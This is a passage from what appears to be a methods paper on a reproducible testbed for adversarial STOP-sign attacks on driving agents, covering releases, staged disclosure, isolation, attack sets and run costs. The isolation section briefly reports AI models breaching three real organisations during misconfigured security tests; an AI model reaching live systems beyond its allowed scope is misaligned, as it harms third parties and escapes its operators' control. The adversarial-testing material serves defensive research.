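- **A container**, which packages the programs with the exact versions of the software they need. The graphics driver usually stays outside, so the group has to record it separately, along with the model of the graphics card.
- **A parts list** for hardware. Shen and colleagues ask for circuit diagrams, board layouts, a bill of materials and a detailed procedure.
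- **An attack reference set** with the finished patterns, the random controls, and the agent, junction and attacker's access for which the group made each pattern.

The released settings must be those used in the published run. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* compared papers with their code and found that, for 8 of 63 papers, the released code contained a different value from the one in the paper. In one case, the paper listed a weight for a term that the code always set to zero. Generating the paper's settings tables from the settings file avoids such mismatches.

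The reference set also lets newcomers check their installation. If a known pattern causes failures on 40 of 100 seeds in the original set-up but only 5 of 100 in theirs, the set-ups differ in some way, and they should find the difference before testing anything new.

### Maintenance, remote access and isolation

Someone has to repair the testbed when a driver or library changes. The release should name a maintainer and a successor, and state how long the work is funded. A university group could hand the testbed to a foundation or to the simulator's maintainers when the grant ends. The testbed should not depend on any online service, given what happened to SVL. The results should be kept in a public archive as well as on the competition's website, since the CARLA Leaderboard lost its old records when it moved. When the simulator changes, the maintainer should run the reference agents on both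 the old and new versions and publish both sets of scores.

Groups without a graphics processor need remote access. They could upload an agent in a container and get back the logs. Every agent would then run on the same computer, making the delays comparable. The operator has to pay for the computing time, limit each group's use, and protect the server from the uploaded code. Remote access can work for physical robots too. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes AutoEval, a system that completed about 850 episodes on a robot arm in 24 hours with three human interventions, although it doesn't test robustness.

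Some material may need a staged release. A group can probably publish patterns immediately if they were fitted to research agents that no car uses. If a pattern also works on a car on sale, the group should tell the manufacturer first and give it time to respond. Meanwhile, it can publish the scoring code, the results and a checksum of the pattern file, and share the pattern itself with groups that agree to keep it private. When the file is released, readers can use the checksum to confirm that it is the one the group tested. The delay needs an end date, because readers without the pattern cannot check the result.

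The testbed must have no connection to live systems. In July 2026, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. The containers should therefore have no internet access during a run, and the group should confirm this by trying to reach an outside address from them before the run starts. The group should insert a false satellite position into the data stream rather than broadcast it, because a transmitter could affect other people's receivers. On the track, a safety driver needs a brake that the software can't override.

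### Trade-offs

#### Fidelity and cost

With 100 seeds, the 18 conditions require 1,800 runs. At two minutes each, one computer needs 60 hours. If a more realistic simulator takes half an hour per run, as in the tests by Ul Haq and colleagues, the same 60 hours allow only six runs of each condition. Zero failures in six runs leave an upper limit of 39% on the failure rate. More realistic images are worth the extra time only if using simpler ones would change the outcome, and a small physical check can help to decide whether it would.

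Choosing driving software involves a similar compromise. Wong and colleagues consider Apollo and Autoware more realistic than the Leaderboard agents but much harder for a new group to set up. The Leaderboard agents are probably better for a first test, as long as the claim is only about those agents, not about cars on the road.

#### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed set of patterns takes little compute to run and gives comparable results from year to year, but developers can tune a defence to it. Adaptive attacks come closer to the worst case, although their strength depends on who designs them.

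The test should include both a fixed set of attacks and new ones, and report the results separately. A defence that fails against the fixed set needs no further testing, but passing is only the minimum requirement. Successful new attacks can go into the next version of the set. Wong and colleagues propose a leaderboard where some teams submit attacks and others submit agents. This would spread the work of finding strong attacks, provided attackers get as much credit as defenders.

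#### A stable benchmark and one that developers tune to

Results are comparable over time only if the benchmark stays the same, but developers gradually adapt their models to it. Evidence from robot arms suggests that keeping some seeds secret is not enough to solve this problem. Jiang and colleagues drew new starting states for LIBERO from the same generator, and the success rates of three models changed by less than one percentage point. On CALVIN, another robot-arm benchmark, they varied the positions of the blocks, which the official test keeps fixed, while staying within the range used in training. The best of three models then completed an average of 3.14 tasks in a row out of five, down from 4.17.

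The models had apparently adapted to the narrow conditions of the test and not to its particular samples. Testing with new seeds for the same junction would not reveal this kind of tuning. From the start, a STOP-sign test should vary the junction, the height and angle of the sign, and the approach speed. The maintainer could keep one version unchanged for comparison and add a version with new junctions every year. A growing difference between an agent's scores on the unchanged and new versions would suggest tuning, provided that older agents score no worse on the new junctions.

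### A small version and a fuller one

| | Small laboratory | Fuller version |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | CARLA on one workstation | The same, then an on-board computer, then a car on a closed track |
| Seeds per condition | 100 | 300 |
| Simulated runs | 1,800 (60 hours at two minutes each) | 5,400 (180 hours) |
| Upper limit after zero failures | 3% | 1% |
| Attacks | Ordinary and adaptive, one search each | Several searches each, some by outside teams |
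| Delay | Recorded once and replayed | Live, on the on-board computer |
| Physical check | Printed signs, filmed at set distances | 60 drives, half of them simulated passes |
| Access | Public archive | Public archive and remote service |

The small version's physical check is open-loop, but it can still show whether the printed pattern affects the model at the distances where the simulated car had to brake. In the fuller version, if none of 30 drives failed in scenarios that had passed in simulation, the upper limit on the rate of false confidence would be 10%. An attack library like *MetAdv*'s could serve as the fuller version's fixed set.

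A group with even less time should drop agent B before it drops any of the controls. Nine conditions with 100 seeds take 30 hours and are enough to test whether the filter helps agent A.
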